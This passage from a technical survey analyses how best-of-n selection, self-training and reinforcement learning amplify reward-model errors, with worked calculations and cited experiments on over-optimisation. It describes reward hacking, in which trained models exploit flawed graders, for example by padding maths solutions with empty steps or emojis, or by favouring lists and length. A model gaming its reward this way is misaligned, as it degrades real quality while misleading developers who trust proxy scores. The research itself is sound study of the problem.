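One round of training with weights exp(r/β) multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant, so k rounds multiply it by exp(kr/β). This is the same as a single round with β divided by k. Suppose the base model gives only the four answers from the earlier example (scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2), each equally often. One round with β = 1 raises the probability of the best answer from 25% to only 32%. Ten such rounds raise it to 86%, as would one round with β = 0.1.

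*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) connects training on selected samples to reinforcement learning. A common form of reinforcement learning maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The best solution gives each answer its base probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra round of self-training is therefore like weakening the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, even though the developer has changed no setting.

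Exponential weights depend on the size of a score, while best-of-n depends only on its rank. Suppose ordinary answers all score about the same, an exploit scores 10 points higher, and β = 1. Each exploit then has exp(10), or about 22,000, times the weight of an ordinary answer. Suppose also that the developer collects eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and about 80 of the 80,000 answers are exploits. If the developer rescales the weights over the whole collection, the exploits have 96% of the weight after one round. Under best-of-8, they would make up 0.8% of the training set.

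Rescaling within each prompt restores the limit. An exploit can then take at most all of the weight in its batch, so with eight answers per prompt its share can grow at most eightfold in a round. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that best-of-n is more robust to exploits than ordinary reinforcement learning because it depends only on rank, and this calculation shows one way it could be. But depending only on rank doesn't protect against exploits over many rounds, because their share can grow up to eightfold each round until they dominate.

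### Pass-or-fail verdicts

If a verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, only the first round of training changes the model. After that round, the model gives only accepted answers, in their original relative proportions, so the verifier accepts all of them in later rounds. The share of good answers stays at the precision that the earlier formula gives, and exploits that pass the verifier don't become more common after the first round. If 20% of the base model's answers are good and the verifier accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, 69% of the model's answers are good after both the first round and the tenth.

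The outcome is different if the verifier's errors are redrawn each time, so that an answer wrongly accepted in one round may fail in the next. With t and f again the shares of good and bad answers that the verifier accepts, each round multiplies the odds of a good answer (the probability of a good answer divided by that of a bad one) by

t / f

In the example, the odds start at 0.25 and are multiplied by 9 in each round, so the share of good answers rises from 20% to 69% and then to 95%. On the hard prompt from earlier, a fixed verifier leaves the model at 32%, whereas one with redrawn errors raises it to 81% and then 97%. Repetition helps here because each round adds a new judgment. If f exceeds t, the multiplier is below 1, and every round makes good answers rarer.

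Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same dividing line for GRPO. In their analysis, the share of bad answers to a prompt shrinks towards zero if t − f is positive, stays constant if it is zero, and grows until bad answers dominate if it is negative. Their experiments with a small model on Python tasks reproduced this dividing line. Neither method can improve on a prompt for which the model never gives a good answer, because there is no good answer to reinforce.

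In GRPO, though, the speed of learning depends on the difference t − f and on how much the rewards vary, whereas in filtered fine-tuning it depends on the ratio t/f. A lenient verifier (t = 90%, f = 60%) and a strict one (t = 40%, f = 10%) both have a difference of 30 points. Starting from 20% good answers, one round of filtered fine-tuning reaches 27% with the lenient verifier and 50% with the strict one. The strict verifier accepts about a quarter as many answers, so the developer has to draw about four times as many to fill the same training set. When Zhou and colleagues held the number of accepted answers fixed, they also found that false positives were harmful and false negatives did almost no harm.

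Real verifiers probably make both kinds of error. A language model that samples its verdict may give varying verdicts on one answer and accept another every time. In the example with 20% good answers, suppose that 1 in 100 of the bad answers always passes, while the other bad answers pass 10% of the time and good ones 90%, with fresh draws each round. The share of good answers rises to 94% after three rounds, then falls to 90% after ten and 75% after twenty. It falls because the verifier randomly rejects a tenth of the good answers each round but none of the bad answers that always pass. Self-training with a pass-or-fail verifier can therefore lead to over-optimisation, even though drawing more samples from an unchanged model would never make an accepted answer less likely to be good.

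### Where a graded score leads

With a graded score, selection continues as long as the model's answers differ in score. Ferbach and colleagues worked out the end result of repeating this process. In each round, the current generator produces K candidates, a user or a reward model picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the candidate's reward, and the next generator trains on the picks. Their example is people choosing one of four pictures from an image generator, but the mathematics applies equally to text.

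They first show that the average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(exp(r)) / exp(r_max)

where r_max is the highest reward that the base model can reach. Progress is therefore fastest while answers vary a lot in reward, and it stops only when they all have the same reward. A pass-or-fail verifier that rejects every failing answer reaches that state in one round because it has only two levels.

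They also prove that if the base model has a positive probability of producing an answer with the highest reward, retraining only on selected answers converges to the base model restricted to its highest-reward answers, in their original proportions. The probability of every other answer goes to zero, even if its reward is only slightly lower. The theorem assumes unlimited training data and a model that can represent any distribution.

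The paper's title describes the process as optimising human preferences because r in the paper stands for the preferences of the people selecting the answers. The proof doesn't require r to be right. If r is a flawed reward model, only the answers it scores highest remain in the limit, so whether many rounds help or harm depends only on the true quality of those answers. If the highest-scoring answers are exploits, only exploits remain.

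Redrawing the errors also helps with graded scores. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the theory to raters who disagree with one another or vary from one occasion to the next. When K is large, an answer's weight is exp(r) multiplied by the average of exp(noise) for that answer. If the noise has the same distribution for every answer, this average is the same for all of them and cancels out, so the noise does not affect where the process goes.

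Normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s multiplies an answer's average weight by exp(s²/2). This factor doesn't cancel if some answers divide raters more than others. An answer whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 is selected as often as an uncontroversial one with an average score 2 points higher. Raters who are right on average can therefore still steer the model towards divisive answers, because the weight grows exponentially with the score, so an occasional very high score raises the average weight more than an equally extreme low score reduces it.

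Zhao and colleagues also prove that pure self-training is unstable. If some of the base model's answers score almost as high as the best, an arbitrarily small error in the reward can send the process to a limit that has no answer in common with the correct one. However, if the error never exceeds η on any answer, the answers that the flawed reward ranks highest have a true reward within 2η of the best. The model ends up with different answers, possibly in a different style or with a different opinion, but they are nearly as good when η is small. Large losses in quality require large errors on at least some answers, as with exploits.

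### Mixing in unselected answers

One remedy is to include base-model or human-written answers in every round's training set. Ferbach and colleagues show that the reward still improves on its starting point, and that the KL divergence from the reference data stays bounded if the share of reference data exceeds (K − 1)/K.

The exploit example shows why this threshold exists. As long as exploits are rare, best-of-8 multiplies their share by almost eight. If 90% of each training set consists of unselected base-model answers, this multiplication applies only to the remaining 10%, so the overall factor is 0.8 and the growth dies out. The share of exploits settles at about 0.4%, four times the original share, and stays there however many rounds follow. If half of the training set is unselected, the factor is 4. Exploits then reach about 7% after three rounds and 43% after five, and eventually fill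 nearly the whole selected half.

The threshold is 50% reference data for K = 2, but 87.5% for K = 8, which leaves little room for selected answers. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the process is stable above the threshold. For example, with K = 8 and 90% reference data, changing every score by up to 0.1 can shift at most 10% of the model's probability from some answers to others. They don't show that exceeding the threshold is necessary for stability, and they leave open whether the process settles down at all below it.

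Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier could label with high confidence. The reward didn't explicitly favour any class, but the class proportions became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When they mixed real pictures into each round, the proportions stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

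In a later experiment on the same dataset, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested this protection when an attacker had manipulated the selections. Real data moved the generator back towards the original distribution, but a limited amount of it did not undo the manipulation.

The developer can also average the distributions in a different way. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, analyse repeated best-of-n in which each new model is a weighted geometric mean of the best-of-n distribution, the current model and the base model. Without the base model in the mix, the process again converges to the top-scoring answers. With it, and with suitable weights, the limit is a compromise in which each answer's probability is proportional to its base probability times

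(share of the final model's answers that score no higher)^(1/β)

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. The equation can be solved for a prompt with very many possible answers, all with distinct scores. If β is greater than 1, repeated rounds converge to best-of-N from the base model, with N = β/(β − 1). A β of 8/7 gives best-of-8, and further rounds don't move the model beyond that. The developer can therefore use β to control the total amount of selection, which otherwise grows without limit over repeated rounds.

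### Imitation in practice

Real fine-tuning departs from perfect imitation, and two methods from 2024 show how. Both train a model to reproduce the best-of-n distribution.

Sessa and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-n answers minimises the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the trained model. This measure penalises the model heavily for missing answers that best-of-n would return, but only lightly for also giving worse ones, so a model that can't match the target exactly tends to spread its probability too widely. Minimising the divergence in the opposite direction concentrates the model on a few answers. Their method, BOND, combines the two divergences.

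In a test on news summarisation with n = 8, the combination came close to the best-of-n distribution by both measures. The model trained with ordinary fine-tuning alone reached lower score percentiles. One round of ordinary fine-tuning may therefore apply less pressure than best-of-n with the same n, in which case the n^k rule would overstate how quickly errors compound.

The same paper tests repeated selection. When the researchers trained towards a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 target, the reward rose and then levelled off, sooner for smaller n. The reward kept rising when they instead updated the reference model every 1,000 steps and trained towards the best of two or four of its answers. The identity predicts both results. However, these curves show the proxy reward, so they confirm that selection accumulates but don't show what happened to the true reward. Google used a version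 of the method to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

This version, J-BOND, should limit the effect of exploits in one part of its training signal. That part compares a new answer with two answers from the reference model and penalises the new one only if it scores below both. It therefore treats an exploit with an enormous score the same as an average answer that beats one of the two. The other part of the signal still trains on the higher-scoring of the two reference answers, so the model can learn an exploit from it.

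*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) studies how high a win rate any method could achieve for a given KL divergence. The win rate is the probability that an answer from the new model scores at least as high as one from the base model. For best-of-n, it equals the average percentile calculated earlier (89% for n = 8), and the paper proves that no method can do much better at the same divergence. The proof assumes that the ranking is correct. With a flawed reward model, best-of-n is nearly the most efficient way to raise the win rate measured by that reward model's scores, including its mistakes.

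The BoNBoN training method uses both the best and the worst of the n answers. It fine-tunes the model on the best answer and also trains it to prefer the best to the worst by a margin calculated from the known best-of-n distribution. With n = 8 on a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the trained model achieved a high win rate while the average length of its answers changed little, and other training methods needed larger changes to win as often.

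BoNBoN also trains on the worst answers, so the reward model's mistakes can affect training in a second way. If a good answer wrongly gets the lowest score, BoNBoN uses it as an example of what to avoid, whereas plain fine-tuning only leaves it out of the training set.

### Why random errors might average out

Perfect imitation treats every prompt separately, but a real model answers all prompts with the same weights and can't store a separate answer for each, so it has to learn patterns that many training examples share. This suggests that fine-tuning should filter out some errors and spread others. The argument that follows needs experiments to confirm it.

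Suppose a model can learn from its training set only how long answers should be, and random scoring errors make each selected answer about 100 words longer or shorter. Over 10,000 examples, these errors change the average length by only about one word. If the reward model instead favours length, so that selected answers are 30 words too long, the average shifts by 30 words however large the training set is, and the model carries that shift over to new prompts.

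With best-of-n, if two verifiers have the same precision on a prompt, their users receive the same share of bad answers, whether or not those answers have anything in common.

Language models have far more capacity than this, and the argument weakens in three places. One concerns how the model chooses its answers. Next-token training teaches a model to match the frequencies in its data, including the frequency of mistakes. Suppose that for some type of question, 40% of the training answers are right and 60% are wrong. A model that samples its answers will be wrong about 60% of the time, however the wrong answers are distributed. A model that always gives its most probable answer will usually be right if the wrong answers are scattered over many possibilities, and wrong if they are all the same. Averaging therefore helps much more when the model gives its most probable answer than when it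 samples.

Even a verifier that errs at random can put a systematic error into the training set. It can only accept wrong answers that the base model produces, and models tend to repeat the same mistakes.

The model can also memorise individual examples if training runs long enough. Random errors would then persist on the training prompts but would be less likely to appear on new ones.

Generalisation can also make exploits spread faster than the calculations for perfect imitation predict. Under perfect imitation, an exploit can't appear on a prompt where the base model never writes it. But a real model trained on 80 examples of the same exploit might learn to use it on all kinds of prompts. The theory doesn't predict how many examples that would take.

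The closest broad evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives the model can learn to trigger may halt its progress or make it collapse. This fits the argument, but reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning in many other ways, so the survey can't isolate the effect of averaging.

A direct test would use one base model, one set of prompts and two faulty verifiers with the same precision. One verifier would accept bad answers at random, and the other would accept bad answers with a particular feature, such as an opening phrase. Researchers would fine-tune a copy of the model for each verifier, using equal numbers of accepted answers, and compare both copies with best-of-n on prompts left out of training. If the argument is right, the two verifiers should do equal damage in best-of-n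 but unequal damage after fine-tuning, and the feature should appear more often in answers to the new prompts. Repeating the test with larger models and longer training would show whether the advantage shrinks as models become able to memorise.

### When learning to answer is easier than learning to judge

The analysis so far has taken the reward model's errors as given. In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026) ask where those errors come from, and compare two ways to use a fixed number of training examples. One is to fine-tune a model on good answers. The other is to train a reward model on the base model's answers, each labelled right or wrong, and use it for best-of-n.

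The fine-tuning answers come from a source that serves as the paper's gold standard, not from the model being trained, and no reward model selects them. The results therefore compare best-of-n with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and apply to self-training only by analogy.

Each answer is a binary string of length T. A fixed target rule produces the correct string one symbol at a time, and the learner chooses from a set of candidate rules whose complexity is d. For best-of-n, the paper also assumes that the base model's probability of answering correctly is at least p on every prompt, where p is called the coverage.

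Fine-tuning does best when the target rule is among the candidates and the training answers follow it exactly. With M training examples, and leaving out constants, the fine-tuned model's error rate is then at most about

d × log(T) / M

If only the last symbol counts, as when a checker looks only at the final answer to a maths problem, the corresponding limit for best-of-n can grow in proportion to T rather than log(T), which is only about 7 when T is 1,000. The fine-tuned model is trained on every step of a correct solution, whereas the reward model has to learn about those steps from a label on the final answer alone. If the label covers the entire string, the limit for best-of-n also depends only on log(T), and most of the disadvantage disappears.

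The result changes if no candidate rule matches the target exactly. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case in which one candidate would always get the last symbol right, but fine-tuning selects another that always gets it wrong. This happens because training gives every symbol equal weight although only the last one counts, and because the model is trained to continue correct beginnings but in use has to continue its own, including any mistakes.

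Best-of-n avoids this failure because the base model writes the answers and the new rule only judges them. Let κ be the lowest error rate that any reward model in the set can achieve on the base model's answers. Again leaving out constants, the theorem limits the failure rate of best-of-n to about

n × κ + (1 − p)^n

at the best choice of n. The second term is the chance that none of the n answers is correct, and the first allows for the reward model misjudging any of them. With p = 10% and κ = 1%, the best n is about 22 and the limit is about 32%. This is the same conflict between coverage and error that Huang and colleagues found for best-of-n with a given reward model.

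Best-of-n can also outperform fine-tuning when the target rule is among the candidates but the training answers don't follow it symbol by symbol. In the paper's example, fine-tuning does no better than a coin toss on the last symbol until the number of training examples reaches about half the number of candidate rules times T. Both methods eventually succeed, but the number of training examples best-of-n needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

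The researchers built these failures of fine-tuning as worst cases to show what can happen, and fine-tuning may do better on a typical task. Self-training also has features of both cases in the comparison. Its training answers come from the model itself, so the model can produce each of them, which resembles the favourable case for fine-tuning. But a filter that checks only final answers lets through many different routes to the same result, some with faulty steps, which resembles the case where the training answers don't follow a single rule. The theorems don't show which resemblance matters more.

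## Experiments that use one reward model both ways

The calculations so far assume a pattern of errors. Researchers can also take a trained reward model, with whatever errors it has, and use it both to select answers and to train the model that writes them. Most of these experiments train by reinforcement learning, and only a few include self-training.

### A gold reward model in place of human raters

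Gao and colleagues built the design that many later experiments copy. They needed a true reward for a very large number of answers, and human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this gold reward model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, always labelling the one with the higher gold score as better. They set aside a tenth of the comparisons for testing and trained the proxies, smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

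The researchers then used each proxy in two ways. In the first, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote n answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one the proxy scored highest. In the second, they trained the same language model against the proxy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

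Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. Measured from the base model's average, the gold score closely followed these curves:

Best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the improvement. The two methods have different values of α and β. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at

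d = α / (2β)

and the gain at the peak is α²/(4β). Halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. The curve is symmetric, so the whole gain has gone by d = α/β, twice the distance to the peak.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers chosen for illustration, the gold score peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 147 samples. A quarter of the gain is lost at d = 3, which takes about 22,000 samples, and all of it is lost at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. Best-of-n can over-optimise under this curve, but sampling would become too expensive for most developers long before the gain disappeared.

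Nothing similar slows the decline in reinforcement learning. Its curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where log d = α/β, so the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If both trends held throughout, a run that peaked after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700. In the best-of-n example, losing the whole gain took more than 160,000 times as many samples as reaching the peak.

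We can roughly estimate how self-training would have done from the rule that k rounds of best-of-n equal best-of-n^k. With the same α and β, the gold score would peak after two or three rounds of best-of-8 and fall back almost to the base model's level after eight rounds. This assumes perfect imitation, a fixed reward model, and a curve that holds far beyond the range of the experiment.

The best-of-n curve is well supported within that range. The researchers chose its form from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve is less reliable at short distances because its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right.

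Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so their errors did less damage. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance, whatever their size. The researchers tried only two sizes of language model, and size mattered less than they had expected. The model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

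### Why KL divergence can't rank the methods

Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain, and also to produce the same decline. This doesn't mean it amplifies the reward model's errors less, because KL divergence measures every change in the answers, including those unrelated to quality.

If training leads a model to end every answer with a particular farewell that the base model writes once in 1,000 answers, that change alone adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of KL divergence from the base model without improving the answers. Best-of-512 adds only 5.24 nats in total. A useful change can be much smaller. If half of the base model's answers are correct, a system that returns only the correct ones has moved just 0.69 nats. Best-of-n moves away from the base model only through selection by score. Reinforcement learning changes the weights at every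 step, building on the previous step, and some of the resulting drift has no effect on the reward.

Gao and colleagues therefore also plotted the gold score against the proxy score, which both methods optimize. On this plot the two methods looked much more alike. Early in training, reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold, so it needed a bigger rise in the proxy score for the same gain in gold score. Later it reached a higher peak in gold score than best-of-n did. One possible reason is that training can make a model often give good answers that would rarely appear even in a large batch from the base model. Training against a flawed reward model may therefore give better answers than selecting with it, if the developer can stop at the right moment.

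### KL penalties as early stopping

In reinforcement learning, developers often use a KL penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point, to limit over-optimisation. When Gao and colleagues varied the size of this penalty, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the run had reached. A run with a large penalty followed the same curve as a run without one but settled at an earlier point on it, so stopping the unpenalised run at that point would have given the same result.

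The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the gold score didn't rise with it. A developer who watched only the proxy score would have concluded that the penalty was helping. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the model from its recent versions, and that limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, though the researchers could not explain why.

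### Several reward models in place of one

If one reward model overrates a bad answer, another may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether a group of reward models, called an ensemble, could protect both methods from such errors in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They repeated the gold-model design with open models, using a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, proxy reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold reward model with 7 billion. In some experiments they also reversed a quarter of the preference labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

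Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models give a bad answer a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a good answer 1.5. The bad answer has the higher average, 2 against 1.5, but its lowest score is 1, below the good answer's 1.5. The variance of the bad answer's scores is 4, so subtracting half the variance from its average leaves 0, while the good answer, whose scores don't vary, stays at 1.5.

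The researchers tested best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. With proxies of 44 million parameters, neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty led to over-optimisation, but the plain average did when some labels were wrong. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. These gains were measured at n = 12,500, where a single reward model may be well past its peak. A developer who chose a smaller n would have avoided some of that loss without an ensemble.

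The same five-model ensembles protected PPO less than best-of-n, at least over the 3,000 training steps of these runs. Taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance reduced PPO's over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. This combination didn't noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score.

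### Errors that every member shares

Ensembles work only if their members make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how different those mistakes are. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed within each size. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times into a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size.

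The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but they disagreed much more when used to select answers. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers from the same batch of 16 more than half the time, for both summaries and conversations. Reward models also rated a chosen answer higher if they shared pretraining with the reward model that chose it. Part of the error therefore comes from pretraining, and reward models built on the same pretrained model share it.

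Ensembles did better when their members had different pretraining seeds. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest proxy reward models, a separate, larger reward model compared the selected answers with ordinary samples. Answers selected by these ensembles won 90% of the comparisons, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model.

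Under reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while training continued to raise the proxy reward. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. Some failures occurred with every ensemble. In the conversation task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. In another task, where the reward measured only factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so neither averaging the members' scores nor penalizing their variance could detect them.

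Eisenstein and colleagues tracked these habits in the trained models, but best-of-n can amplify them too. If a base model wrote lists 8% of the time and every reward model scored any list above any plain answer, best-of-8 would return a list 49% of the time.

Their explanation is that reward models disagree near the kinds of answers they were trained on, where the data support several interpretations. Far from those answers, the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. An ensemble therefore helps mainly against errors that differ between members, including many caused by noisy labels. It does little against systematic errors that all members learned from the same data. More recently, researchers have looked for ensembles that need less compute and are more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on reward-model design, describes several: reward models that share most of their weights,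 averages of the weights of several reward models, and systems that route each prompt to specialised parts of one model.

### What a simulated true reward can hide

In all of these experiments, a gold reward model stood in for the true reward, so any mistake it made counted as correct. If the gold model overrates long answers, for example, a system that pads its answers appears to improve. The experiments measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but they can't detect where the gold model itself differs from people's judgments.

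An evaluator trained on the same data as the proxy can make the same errors, so its scores may rise when the answers have not improved. Eisenstein and colleagues found direct evidence of this problem. They had judged answers with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies. When they instead used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data, they detected more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

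Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may resemble one another more than any of them resembles a human rater. Their simulation also leaves out the errors raters make when they choose answers that only appear to do what they want. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that can.

These numbers also come from small models from 2022 and 2023. A stronger base model produces good answers more often, but it may also find exploits in the reward model that a one-billion-parameter model never would, so the best n for current systems could be higher or lower than the peaks in these experiments. The pattern of quality rising and then falling is more likely to carry over than any specific value of α, β or n.

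### Good for selection, poor for training

In the experiments so far, a better reward model has improved the results of both methods. That doesn't always happen, because best-of-n uses only the order of the answers' scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. If such a reward model scores nearly all of the language model's usual answers between 0.500 and 0.501, best-of-n still picks the best answer each time. But reinforcement learning by policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO, learns from the differences between scores, so it would learn almost nothing from these.

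They proved that the time needed for any given gain in true reward is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

where V is the variance of the proxy reward over the starting model's answers, averaged over the training prompts. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. A reward model with perfect ranking can therefore teach more slowly than one that ranks most pairs of answers wrongly but gives some good answer a much higher score than the rest.

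To test the theory, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models. An established open reward model supplied the true reward. Five proxies correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the model's own answers. A sixth ranked answers exactly as the true reward did but with scores closer together, so its variance was 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. The true reward rose much more slowly when the model was trained on this sixth proxy than on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the less accurate proxies produced better results than training on the true reward.

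The flawed proxies' advantage was limited, because with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. High variance speeds up learning from a proxy's mistakes as well as from its correct judgments. Across the six proxies, the early gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The second correlation is negative in large part because of the perfect ranker, which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to learn from, and they caution that the relation varies with the choice of reward models. Accuracy and variance combined predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

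For self-training, the effect should depend on how the developer uses the scores. Keeping the top answer to each prompt uses only the order of the scores, so squeezing them together leaves the training set unchanged. Exponential weights also depend on the differences between scores. In the earlier example with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and β = 1, the best answer gets 32% of the weight. If all the differences were ten times smaller, it would get about 26%, close to an equal share of 25%. When all the differences shrink by the same factor, the developer could correct for this by choosing a smaller β.

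### Whether benchmarks predict both uses

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for each use. Most questions in their benchmark test whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four. They scored 113 reward models on the benchmark, then used each to pick from 16 answers to prompts in mathematics, coding, factual questions and other tasks. Benchmark scores correlated with average best-of-16 results at 0.87. This makes sense, since picking one answer from four is a small case of best-of-n.

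They also used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, the model that had written those answers, with 17 of the reward models. Before PPO, it averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows four of the 17. The two columns of results come from different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward model built on | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | 73 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
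| Tulu 8B SFT, two sources of preference data | 68 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, high learning rate, three passes | 50 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, reversed preferences | 6 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model in the first row was the best of the 17 for selection but almost useless for training. The one in the third row was among the weaker ones for selection but trained the model about as well as any other. The benchmark could identify reward models bad enough to ruin PPO, but among the decent ones that shared the trained model's origins, those scoring between about 50 and 68 produced nearly the same result.

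Malik and colleagues trace the failures to a mismatch between the reward model and PPO training. PPO gained little when the reward model came from a different model family from the model being trained, or when its preference data covered different prompts. The same mismatch did no visible harm in best-of-16, although the answers came from the same Tulu model. They don't establish why. A reward model from another family may give this model's answers scores that are too close together, as the theory of Razin and colleagues allows, or it may become unreliable as training moves the model's answers further from its original ones. The second explanation would make best-of-n safer, because its answers still come from the base model.

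The test gives limited evidence about over-optimisation for two reasons. The PPO scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the table would not show a later collapse. Picking the best of 16 samples is also mild selection, at which a reward model with rare exploits can still look excellent. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), had already reported that, among the leading reward models of its time, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with results after reinforcement learning.

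### A useful grader that ruined training

Mathematics is a clearer example because a program can check the final answer. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding a learned reward model to this check improved PPO training. They tried a model that estimates whether a whole solution is correct and a process reward model, which scores each step. Earlier research had found both kinds useful for choosing among solutions.

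The base model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 24.9% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. Training on the correctness check alone raised this to 30.6%. Adding the reward model for whole solutions made no difference. Adding the process reward model lowered accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

The cause was that training added up the step scores, so every extra step with a positive score raised the total reward. The model learned to write long strings of steps that contributed nothing, some of them just a single word or an emoji. One such answer received a total of 146, although a single step could score at most 1.

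The researchers fixed this by keeping the same reward model but changing how its step scores were added up. One change subtracts a threshold from every step's score and caps the result at zero, so an extra step can never add to the total. The other subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. The later terms then cancel, so the total equals the first step's score however many steps follow. With both changes, accuracy reached 31.4%, slightly higher than with training on correctness alone.

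This shows that a kind of reward model known to help selection can wreck training. The main experiments don't report best-of-n accuracy for the same reward models, so they don't measure the difference between the two uses exactly. Best-of-n with summed step scores would also favour long solutions, but it could choose only from what the base model writes, and a base model seldom fills a solution with hundreds of empty steps. PPO made such solutions common by rewarding each small move towards them.

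### Tests of self-training itself

None of these reinforcement-learning results transfers directly to self-training. Tajwar and colleagues did study self-training, both by fine-tuning on the best of n answers and by reward-weighted regression, which uses exponential weights. They varied how often the model drew new answers while keeping the total amount of data the same.

The first experiments used a toy problem in which an answer is a string of ten symbols. In one version the highest reward went to strings the base model rarely wrote, and in the other to strings it often wrote. When good answers were rare, fine-tuning on the best of n learned much faster with small, frequently refreshed batches than with large batches that grew stale. Stale batches did little harm when good answers were common.

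The same pattern appeared in language models trained against a learned proxy. In one task, the true reward was highest for the shortest answers, which the base model rarely gave, and fresher samples led to higher true reward. In another, the true reward was highest for answers of typical length, and fresher samples made little difference. The researchers then trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on general instructions and used a gold reward model to judge the results. Reward-weighted regression again did better with fresher samples.

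Taking two training steps on each batch of best-of-n answers gave a better result than taking one, but taking many more made the result worse because the model kept learning to imitate an older version of itself.

Frequent resampling means many small rounds, and the mathematics of repeated selection implies that these optimize against the reward model more strongly than one large round. The stronger optimization helped in these experiments because the proxies were good enough and the best answers were very different from the base model's usual outputs. With a worse proxy, it would lead the model to exploit the reward model's errors sooner. The experiments show how quickly self-training changes the model, but they don't compare it with best-of-n at inference.

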